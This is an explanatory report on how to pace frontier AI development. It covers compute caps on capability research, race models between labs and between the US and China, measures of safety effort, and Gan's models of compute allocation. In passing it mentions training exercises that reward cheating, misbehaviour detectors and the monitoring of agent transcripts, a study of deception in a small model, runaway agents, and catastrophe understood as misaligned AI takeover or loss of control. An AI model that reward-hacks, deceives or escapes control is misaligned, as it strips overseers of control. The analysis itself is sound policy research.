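A cap on capability research needs a rule about what to count. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a paper for the AI Futures Project, proposes counting any use of a company's compute that improves capability at all, even if it also improves safety. The main examples are training stronger models, experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, and running AI models internally to help with any of these. Companies would publish the totals and outside auditors would check them.

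Dean and Larsen admit they can't define the category precisely, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't make large capability gains with the compute the rule exempts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, likewise would rather count harmless work as capability research by mistake than let capability research through, because companies would relabel whatever they could as exempt. The safest definition would count everything a company does as capability research, but would leave no exempt compute for safety research, so Westover and Sheffield exempt "narrow safety activities". They would consider dropping even this exemption if it proved too hard to apply.

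Interpretability research could count as either safety or capability work. Running a finished detector that reads a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour does not make the model more capable, so Dean and Larsen's rule would exempt it. Tracing misbehaviour to its cause in training is less clearly exempt. If the cause is a coding exercise that rewards cheating, repairing the exercise makes the model more honest and also teaches it to write working code. In the August study, Claude used an interpretability technique, adjusting a model's internal activity as it writes, to produce better training examples against sycophancy. An engineer might use the same technique to produce better training examples for other purposes. Much of the research would therefore count as capability work, although the monitoring that results from it would not.

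Read literally, the rule counts calibration training as capability research, even though such training seems easier to exempt because calibration has so little correlation with accuracy. A well-calibrated agent can recheck the steps where its confidence is low and finish longer tasks, which makes it more capable in practice. The rule would also cover Scientist AI if Bengio is right that training for honesty makes a model more accurate.

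A better tool for testing code would protect the public by catching security flaws before release. It would also let developers reward correct code automatically during post-training, and improve the coding agents that help build the next model. The rule would rightly count this as capability research. But one engineer might write the tool in a few weeks with hardly any compute, and Westover and Sheffield regard activities that use so little compute as negligible. The rule would then count only the training runs that used the tool, not the work of inventing it.

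A strict rule can also discourage useful safety work. Under a cap, calibration training would compete for the same compute as a bigger model, and a company would often earn more from the bigger model. The calibration training would widen Carlsmith's margin if it extended the safety range more than the frontier, but the rule depends only on whether the frontier moves. A regulator could weigh the two effects, but it would have to estimate both, and companies would dispute the estimates.

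The size of the spillover also matters. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses an economic model of how a lab divides its compute. It finds that committing a fixed share to safety has little downside, even before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability. Nobody has a good measurement of how often it does. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) assumes for its forecasts that putting 25% of compute into safety research would advance capability as much as putting another 5% into capability research.

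Carlsmith points out that a simple halt is easier to design than a slowdown that lets alignment research continue. The AI Futures Project has suggested avoiding much of the need to separate safety research from capability research by having the government require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this compute for capability research would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. The share would start at about 5%, low enough that some cheating would be tolerable. But a company might keep its newest code and algorithms out of the safety experiments so that rivals couldn't copy them, and researchers would then learn less about the models that most need study.

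## Whether competition rules out a change of priorities

A company that has to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety research has less left for its next model, and a rival in a country without such a rule loses nothing. Opponents of a shift towards safety often treat this as decisive. Their argument has four steps:

1. A developer that moves effort to safety slows down.
2. Its rivals don't.
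3. The rivals therefore build the dangerous systems anyway, at about the same time as before.
4. So the careful developer loses ground and the world is no safer.

A developer can slow down by a little or a lot. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled a lab that takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the lab cuts the share of its compute that goes to capability research from 50% to 25%, it arrives only about four months later, partly because research has diminishing returns to compute and partly because the lab keeps adding chips. A four-month delay could still let a competitor get there first.

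The second and third steps are predictions about what rivals will do, which depends on what they stand to gain and lose.

### A game with two developers

Imagine two companies competing for a market worth 100, in billions of dollars if you like. Each can hurry or take care. If they make the same choice they split the market equally, and if only one hurries it gets 80 and the careful one gets 20. Whenever at least one of them hurries, there is a 20% chance of an accident that turns the public against AI and costs each company 50, no matter who caused it. That takes an average of 10 off each company's result. The table gives the average result for one of the companies, first in this game and then with one thing changed at a time:

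| | Both take care | It hurries, rival takes care | It takes care, rival hurries | Both hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 50 | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| An accident costs each company 200 | 50 | 40 | −20 | 10 |
| The company that caused the accident also pays its victims 400 | 50 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Customers prefer careful products, so a careful company gets 55 against a hasty one's 45 | 50 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

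In the original game, each company does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. A company that hurries gets 70 instead of 50 if its rival is careful, and 40 instead of 10 if its rival also hurries. Both companies therefore hurry and get 40, although each would get 50 if both took care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people usually have it in mind when they say competition rules out restraint.

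If the shared loss from an accident is larger, say 200 for each company, a company does best by copying its rival. It will take care if it is sure the rival is doing so, and hurry if it isn't. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a rabbit if they expect the others to leave. An agreement to take care would hold without penalties, provided each company could check on the other.

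But no shared loss, however large, will make a company take care if it expects its rival to hurry. The accident is then equally likely whether or not the company takes care, so the loss doesn't affect its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the same effect in a model of the race to AGI, and concludes that even a very large catastrophe won't necessarily deter everybody, contrary to a common intuition.

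Liability works better because it falls on the company responsible. If both companies hurry, I assume that each is equally likely to have caused the accident. With a payment of 400, taking care is best whatever the rival does. The same is true of any payment above 300, but 300 is already three times the value of the whole market, so the companies would need insurance to pay it. A payment between 100 and 300 produces a stag hunt, in which each company does best by taking care if its rival does and by hurrying if its rival hurries. Customers who care about safety can also solve the problem, in this example by giving the careful company slightly more than half of the market.

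The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* applies this reasoning to the choice between building superintelligence and not building it. If winning the race is worth $W$, a disaster costs $D$, and $p$ is the chance that whoever builds it causes a disaster, each side prefers a joint pause to building alone when

$$p > \frac{W}{W + D}$$

If a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is a 10% probability of disaster. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of at least 10%, so by their own estimates they could be in a stag hunt if they think a disaster would be at least that bad. The post's author says the hard part would be verification and assurance. One commenter pointed out that the threshold is higher for a leader who hopes superintelligence will save him from dying of old age.

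### What happens in larger races

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between any number of teams, $n$, to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if another team's AI works. The variable $e$ measures enmity, so a team with $e = 1$ thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

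Suppose nobody knows how skilled anyone is, including themselves. By cutting its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, a team raises its chance of winning by about $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing to a rival. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the cost are equal when

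$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or the teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. With $\mu = 1$, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Every team knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

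In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them, and when they know something about skill levels rather than nothing. A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead. This is awkward for anyone who wants companies to publish their capability test results, although at lower enmity it is safer for teams to know every team's skill than only their own. The risk falls when skill matters more. With two teams, full enmity and $\mu = 4$, the risk is 0%, 8% and 23% in the three columns.

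The model describes a single race with one winner and no second chance. In it, nobody learns from small accidents, no regulator steps in, and more safety always means slower progress. It probably exaggerates the danger from ordinary faults, where safer products also sell better, and fits a sudden race to superintelligence more closely.

In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and spending on safety lowers the risk of doom. If an industry with a fixed total budget splits into more firms, the firms together spend more on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

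When enough firms compete, they keep racing to build AGI even though they expect reaching it to do them more harm than good. This can be rational. Suppose a firm gains 10 if it wins and there is no disaster, loses 100 if there is one, and the chance of disaster is 15%. Even a firm that was certain to win would expect to lose 6.5. But if its rivals are going to build AGI anyway, it expects to lose 15 by staying out and about 12 by joining with a one-in-three chance of winning. So it joins, unless joining would raise the risk of disaster by more than about 2.7 percentage points. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* uses this reasoning to explain why company leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it. The same reasoning also explains why they might sincerely want rules for everybody.

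One less obvious policy result is that giving every firm more resources, which always brings AGI sooner, can also make it safer when there are few firms, because they spend part of the extra money on safety. Restricting compute could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few leaders. A firm that can make a believable promise to go slowly should lead its rivals to slow down too, and a cautious public project could have a similar effect.

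These conclusions depend on the assumptions. In an earlier model by one of the same economists (Polborn 2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes each one less reckless. Economists have not settled whether a government should want three frontier companies or ten.

Gan's model also gives an idea of how much a company could achieve alone. When three labs race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all of them, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the comparison matters more than either number. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. The risk then falls by much less than under the common rule, but the racing argument implies that it would not fall at all.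 Gan warns that rivals might not respond this way if the prize were divided differently.

### What pushes companies to hurry

Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and that money has to earn a return. If investors want 10% a year, companies will need profits of about $700 billion a year. Mills writes that frontier labs therefore have to outpace competitors and keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which can be cheaper. A lab that slowed down alone would lose some customers to better models and others to cheap models that had caught up with its own.

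This pressure is a stronger objection to some kinds of slowdown than to others. Data centres can serve customers as well as train models, so a company that did less research could sell more computing power. If all the frontier companies slowed down together, none of them would lose customers to a better American model. They would still compete with cheap open models, which gives them a commercial reason to want any slowdown to cover those models' developers too.

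September's White House accord doesn't remove the competitive pressure on labs. According to Gan, it sets no limit on speed, so a lab would gain as much from hurrying as before. The accord's audits could still lower the risk if they led labs to do more safety work.

Companies also compete for staff and public trust. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, describes how Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and his post had 170 million views. Within days, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. Several earlier resignations by researchers with similar warnings had much less effect, so a company can't easily predict when a resignation will damage its reputation.

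Firms can realistically be expected to compete on safety for some risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. But it finds that frontier companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, and cites reports that they rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. The row with careful customers in the two-developer game therefore fits everyday faults, while rare catastrophes still fit the original game.

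### The case for keeping the American lead

The case for racing is stronger between countries than between companies, because countries can't use lawsuits to make each other take care and don't have customers in the way companies do.

AI may soon do most of the work of scientists, engineers and hackers. The first country to have such AI could use it to speed up research, including on weapons and better AI, so a lead of months might grow into one that nobody could close. Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. If an authoritarian government gained it, elections and treaties might never undo the result. Democracies can't be sure that such a government will hold back. They also need a lead to be careful, because only a country that is ahead can stop to test a dangerous model without falling behind. Researchers with the best models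 to study may also have the best chance of learning how to align them.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out most of this case before arguing against it. The paper traces versions of the case to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, the US government's AI Action Plan, and a 2024 report in which a US commission on China advised Congress to start a programme like the Manhattan Project. It models the race as a game in which each of two countries gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

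### How large the lead is

Estimates of the lead differ, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a Chinese model, about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.

In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). It came third on Artificial Analysis's general ranking. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer American models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It was also much weaker at exploiting security flaws, according to The Decoder's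 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which cites an earlier British estimate that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gave 2.7%, from Stanford's annual survey. These figures are consistent with a seven-month lag, because a model can score about as well on a test as one released much earlier. The US lead may also grow again. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

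A lead of four to nine months would allow the United States to pause briefly for testing, but it could not take the year or two that Amodei wants unless China also slowed down. The size of the lead is therefore a better argument against a long American slowdown than against spending more on safety.

### Replies to the racing argument

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, even for the winner. They list five kinds of catastrophe: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Solving alignment removes only the first. They add that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by locating the submarines and missiles that a country relies on to retaliate. The laws, treaties and institutions that might reduce these dangers take time to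 develop, however good the models are.

Racing also undermines the safety research that is supposed to make it acceptable. Researchers have less time to study each generation of models, and a test that shows a model to be dangerous achieves little if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

The benefit of winning the AI race may also be smaller than it looks. A country might need to be far ahead to dominate its rivals, and AI companies can't reliably stop a determined government from stealing their models. A rival that expected to lose everything might sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

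For these reasons Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 and of racing together from 2 to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant. With their numbers, a country gets 3 against a rival that doesn't race, whether or not it races itself. Against a rival that races, it gets 1 if it races and 0 if it doesn't, so it never does worse by racing. If racing alone were worth even slightly less than 3, the game would become a stag hunt. They tell readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, but their conclusion depends on a small difference in them.

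Their better argument is that a country's choice affects its rival's. If the United States announces a race, Chinese leaders have more reason to join one. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought no such race had started, because governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published many of their best models. That view has become harder to defend since then. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also urges the United States to avoid provoking a race, and to work on safety both alone and with others.

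Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence. This might gain time, but better algorithms would eventually let developers manage without the huge data centres that make easy targets. If sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only option left. They leave open whether the threat would reduce the danger overall.

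Another reply, from the AI Futures Project, is that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced secrets to steal. One way to learn from a model is distillation, or training a new model to imitate a stronger one's answers. The US government has accused Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale.

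How much this helps depends on how far Chinese progress relies on American models. As a rough illustration, take a lead of seven months and an American slowdown to half speed for a year. The lead at the end, in months of progress at the old pace, would be:

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American models | Remaining lead |
|---|---|
| None | 1 month |
| Half | 4 months |
| All | 7 months |

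Nobody has measured well how much of Chinese progress depends on American work. The accusations of distillation suggest that some of it does, and Kimi K3's coding results suggest that Chinese companies also do good work of their own. If the United States stopped distillation and theft, Chinese progress would slow, but it would also depend less on how fast American companies went.

### Chinese policy and the shared interest in safety

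Chinese leaders want faster AI development and technological self-reliance, but they also talk about controlling AI's risks and creating a global framework to govern it. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned about cyberattacks and data leaks, and named Claude and GPT as models that could help attackers exploit security flaws. He was also worried about "political rumors" and threats to ideological security, according to ABC News. So when American and Chinese officials both say AI is dangerous, they don't always mean the same danger. Smith thinks a slowdown will require China to become much more frightened than it is.

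Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took a first step at their meeting in Washington that month by agreeing to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries would also set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't let either side check how fast the other is advancing its AI, which players in a stag hunt need to do.

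Cooperation on research is easier than a joint slowdown because neither side has to give up its place in the race. Scientists from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab and ByteDance helped draw up this year's international list of safety research priorities, alongside staff of leading American companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest joint work on alignment techniques, on preventing serious misuse, and on ways to verify that developers keep their agreements. They point out that rivals cooperated substantially during the Cold War.

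A country can gain from making its rival's AI safer even if it gets nothing in return. Suppose a Chinese model had a 5% chance of causing a computer attack that would cost the United States $1 trillion. An American monitoring method that reduced the chance to 3% would be worth $20 billion to the United States, even if China got it free. But a training method that also made the model much better at hacking could easily cost the United States more than that. Rivals can therefore share tests, monitoring methods and accident reports more readily than training methods. Some of the alignment research that Amodei wants more time for involves training methods, so it would be harder to share.

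## How much effort safety gets and how much it should get

Whether a company could afford more safety research than its rivals depends partly on how much it already does. Nobody has a good figure for the total amount of safety research. Researchers and journalists have counted papers, staff, computing power and published test results, but each count leaves out something important.

### Counting papers

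The broadest count comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which used a language model to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading academic conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from about 35 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to about 1,300 in 2025 (6.4%). The conferences also grew, so the yearly number of papers on other topics rose by about 12,000 over the same period.

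Part of the rise may come from how papers are classified. Silva counts a paper as safety research if it is mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and puts work on the robustness or uncertainty of narrow or deployed models under reliability. A 2020 paper that made an image classifier harder to fool would count as reliability research, while similar work on a language model in 2025 might count as safety research. The 6.4% figure also probably leaves out some research on calibration.

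Silva is more concerned about the boundary between safety and ethics, which places research on discrimination and privacy under ethics. Direct harm to society comes up in 78% of the ethics papers but only 11% of the safety papers. Silva argues that a field that defines safety this way overlooks the harm AI already does to Black people. Anyone who wants "safety" to get a larger share of research therefore has to say which harms they mean.

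The share is higher in company publications. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability together made up about 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with risks in real use such as persuasion, misinformation, medical advice or hallucination. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies have commercial reasons not to study or publicise faults in their own products.

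A smaller count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), used a model to classify the titles of 378 blog posts and papers published by three companies over time. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. The fall may only mean that Anthropic's product teams had started to publish more. Titles also don't show how much work went into each publication, so a short blog post counts as much as a year's work by twenty people.

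### Staff, compute and published tests

Staff numbers would avoid that problem, but companies rarely publish them by type of work. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, or a few hundred people (Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). The total depends on who counts as a safety worker. An engineer who builds a secure test environment might be listed under safety, security or neither.

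Staff numbers are also becoming a poorer guide to effort because AI now does much of the work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. For monitoring, Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week for further checks, but only about 50 reach a human reviewer.

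Compute is easier to measure. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is the best figure any leading company has provided, but it covers only one week at one company. Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels and that Anthropic normally plans its compute as a single pool rather than by type of work.

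A small share can still be a lot of money. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to the registration statement for its share sale, which Gan cites. If half to three quarters of that went to research, 6% of the research compute would have cost roughly $170 million to $250 million that quarter. That is several times what Bengio's LawZero raised in its first few months.

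The 6% may also understate Anthropic's effort. According to IT之家, the company points out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A researcher can spend a month designing a test that takes an hour to run. Compute is still useful for comparing one year with the next, and Anthropic chose this measure partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs (Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

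Other companies disclose less. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about 10% of that went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and other research. Some of this may have been safety work, but outsiders can't tell how much. Epoch AI has also separated spending on research compute from spending on compute that serves customers at Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, but its figures don't show safety spending separately.

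Published test results are another sign of what companies care about. *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) cites Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026, which finds that developers publish far fewer results on responsible-AI benchmarks than on capability benchmarks. Companies may run safety tests without publishing the results, so sparse reporting doesn't prove that they do little testing. The index also counts 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. That rise is hard to interpret because far more people were using AI and more journalists were looking for failures.

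By all these figures, safety gets a minority of the effort, probably a small one. The figures don't show whether that is too little, because 6% might be plenty if a modest amount of research could make AI safe.

### Twenty per cent and one third

In July 2023, as Gan notes, OpenAI pledged to devote, over the next four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. It set up a "superalignment" team to do the work. In May 2024 both leaders of the team left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the promised amount.

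Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, safety's share of its compute would have shrunk, because the pledge covered 20% of the compute secured by mid-2023 and OpenAI has bought far more since. If its compute had doubled every year, the promised amount would have been 10% of the total after one year and little more than 1% after four. A company that wants safety research to keep pace with capability research has to promise a share of its future compute.

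In 2024 Bengio and others called in *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's share of research compute for safety, 6%, would have to rise more than fivefold to reach a third, but the comparison is rough. Budgets include salaries, which probably make up a larger part of the cost of safety research than of other research, and "ethical use" covers work that Anthropic may not have counted.

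The AI Futures Project has suggested a minimum for safety that starts at about 5% of a company's total compute. Anthropic's 6% is a share of its research compute alone. If research takes between half and three quarters of Anthropic's total compute, safety takes only 3% to 4.5% of the total, and the company would have to do more to meet even this low minimum.

Twenty per cent and one third are round numbers, useful for getting attention. Economists have tried to work out what the figure should be.

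### What the size of the risk would justify

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from what people already pay to avoid dying and compares AI with Covid-19. In 2020 the United States gave up about 4% of its economic output to deal with a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of the population. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

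His main argument uses the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from evidence such as the extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. It is around $10 million in the United States. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of economic output per head.

But the value of safety spending depends on how much risk it removes. If output per person is $85,000 a year, spending 1% of it on safety for ten years costs each person $8,500, which is worthwhile if it lowers their risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, removing a hundredth of that risk would be more than enough to justify the spending. If the chance is only 0.05%, the spending wouldn't be worthwhile even if it eliminated the risk entirely.

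The best amount therefore depends on how well the spending works as well as on the size of the risk. In a simplified version of the problem, let $p$ be the risk without any spending, $V$ the value of a life and $h$ the amount per person that halves the risk each time people spend it. The best total per person is

$$x^* = \frac{h}{\ln 2}\,\ln\frac{pV\ln 2}{h}$$

or nothing if this is negative. Spread over ten years, it comes to these shares of output:

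| Cost per person of halving the risk | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| $10,000 | None | 3.3% | 7.2% |
| $100,000 | None | None | 33% |

(The 33% is too high, because people who gave up a third of their income would value each remaining dollar more.)

When safety research is cheap and effective, even a large risk justifies spending only about 1% of output on it. When it is expensive, the right amount ranges from nothing to an enormous sum, depending on the risk. Two people who agree that AI is dangerous can therefore disagree completely about how much to spend.

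Jones's model also allows for uncertainty about how well safety spending works. In most of his simulations, spending at least 1% of output a year is justified, even if people place no value on future generations. For the United States, that would be roughly $300 billion a year, which is hundreds of times what Anthropic's safety compute seems to cost and about a fifth of the $1.4 trillion a year that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend on scaling AI.

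The calculation estimates the value of safer AI but can't show that researchers know how to produce it. A field with a few hundred specialists could not spend $300 billion sensibly next year. Much of the money would have to go towards training people, securing data centres or paying for slower development. Gan notes that Jones ends by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, should pay for safety research.

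### Taking compute from research or from customers

Companies order most of their chips well in advance, so in the short run a company that wants more compute for safety has to take it from something else. Gan uses a model to examine whether it should come from capability research or from customers.

The model covers the same stretch of AI progress as Gan's model of racing labs. That stretch ends when AI outperforms the best human experts, and it takes 18 months at full speed. At full speed, a company puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, and the pace of capability research depends on the square root of the compute it gets.

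Suppose the company moves ten points from capability research to safety. Capability research falls from 50% to 40%, and its pace falls to

$$\sqrt{40/50} = \sqrt{0.8} \approx 89\%$$

of what it would otherwise be. If the amount of compute were fixed, the company would need $18/0.89 \approx 20.1$ months. But compute keeps growing, and a company that reaches the later stages later has more chips when it gets there. With compute doubling every six months and a square-root return, research capacity doubles every twelve. Completion therefore comes after

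$$T = 12\log_2\left(1 + \frac{2^{18/12}-1}{\sqrt{0.8}}\right) \approx 19.3$$

months, a delay of about five or six weeks.

If the ten points come from customers instead, capability research keeps its 50% and nothing is late. Customers lose more than a fifth of their compute. The model assumes that companies cut the least valuable uses first, so the value customers get falls by only about 12%. Gan's formulas give these results:

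| | Full speed | Ten points from capability research | Ten points from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, safety, customers | 50%, 5%, 45% | 40%, 15%, 45% | 50%, 15%, 35% |
| Completion | 18 months | 19.3 months | 18 months |
| Customers' share of compute before completion | Unchanged | Unchanged, but better models arrive later | Down by 10 points |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 53% | 57% |

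A catastrophe here means people permanently losing control of AI. The percentages are calculated from assumed risks and are not forecasts. Taking compute from capability research helps more because it gives safety researchers longer to learn before each more dangerous model arrives.

The same formulas can test Bengio's one-third target. In the full-speed case, safety and capability research together take 55% of the compute, so a third of that is about 18% of the total. If all the extra safety compute came from capability research, the company would finish after 19.8 months, less than two months later than at full speed. Without any new chips, it would finish after 21 months. Both delays are shorter than America's four-to-nine-month lead over China, although the model starts from a more advanced stage of AI, when a lead of a few months might matter more.

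Customers may still prefer to give up the compute themselves. When the company reaches the end of the model, capability research can stop, and in Gan's main case all the compute it was using goes to customers at once, raising their share to 95%. Taking compute from capability research delays that gain as well as the better models. If customers have already given up about ten points, they should give up the next one too, because they would lose about 1.7 times as much if it came from capability research, and the danger would fall by only 25% more.

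The answer reverses if customers can't use the freed compute, perhaps because the company built it for training and it is poorly suited to serving them. Taking a percentage point of compute from research then hurts customers slightly less than taking it from them, and still improves safety more. The two sources are equally good when customers end up with about 63.5% of the compute.

The current division of compute also matters. If capability research already takes more than about 64%, losing one percentage point barely slows it, and the compute should come from there in either case. According to Anthropic's registration statement, paying customers accounted for no more than 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes that the company should slow capability research to free compute for extra safety work. That conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because the rest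 of the spending covers free users and internal use as well as research.

Compute spent on safety helps more when it is spent early. In one comparison, customers give up the same value of service under two plans. Giving safety a constant share of about 15% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%, while starting with more than a third and then reducing it lowers the chance to 51%. The second plan does better because early discoveries protect against every later model, and because customers lose less when the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them. A fixed minimum share, such as the AI Futures Project proposes, misses this benefit unless it starts high.

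### What drives the catastrophe figures

Gan treats the AI Futures Project's 75% risk at full speed as the top of a range and also tries lower values. The early-safety plan reduces the risk to 14% if it starts at 25%, and to 5% if it starts at 10%. These figures don't change whether the compute should come from customers or from capability research.

Gan's assumption about the productivity of safety research matters more. He sets it so that a twelve-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which is his reading of another judgement by the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that half of what safety researchers normally learn needs no dedicated compute, such as what they learn by studying models in use. Tripling the safety share from 5% to 15% therefore makes learning only 37% faster.

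Gan then changes what safety research can do while keeping the underlying dangers the same. The right-hand column shows the chance of catastrophe when customers give up enough compute to raise the safety share to 14.5%:

| Assumption | Full speed | More safety compute |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 75% | 58% |
| Safety research is 1.5 times as productive | 51% | 31% |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
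| Half the value of early discoveries is lost by the end | 87% | 77% |
| Danger continues after completion | 99.98% | 99.3% |

(The full-speed figures change too, because the company already does some safety research at full speed.)

If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, nearly tripling its compute barely helps. Supporters of a long slowdown could take that row as a reason to slow down much more, and sceptics as a reason not to bother with a larger safety budget. The last row is just as important, because the main case assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the best experts, for instance because an AI that is still under control then helps to align its successors. People who expect superintelligence to be harder to control than anything before it have little reason to accept that assumption.

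Gan's model also assumes that compute is the only thing safety research might lack. Ten more points of compute would achieve less if good researchers or good ideas are scarce, and more if AI agents can turn compute into useful safety research. The August study, in which Claude's agents closed most of the gap on deception in a small model, is some evidence that agents can do this. But nobody knows how much closing that gap lowers the chance of losing control of a much stronger system, and a budget based on Gan's model would need that number.

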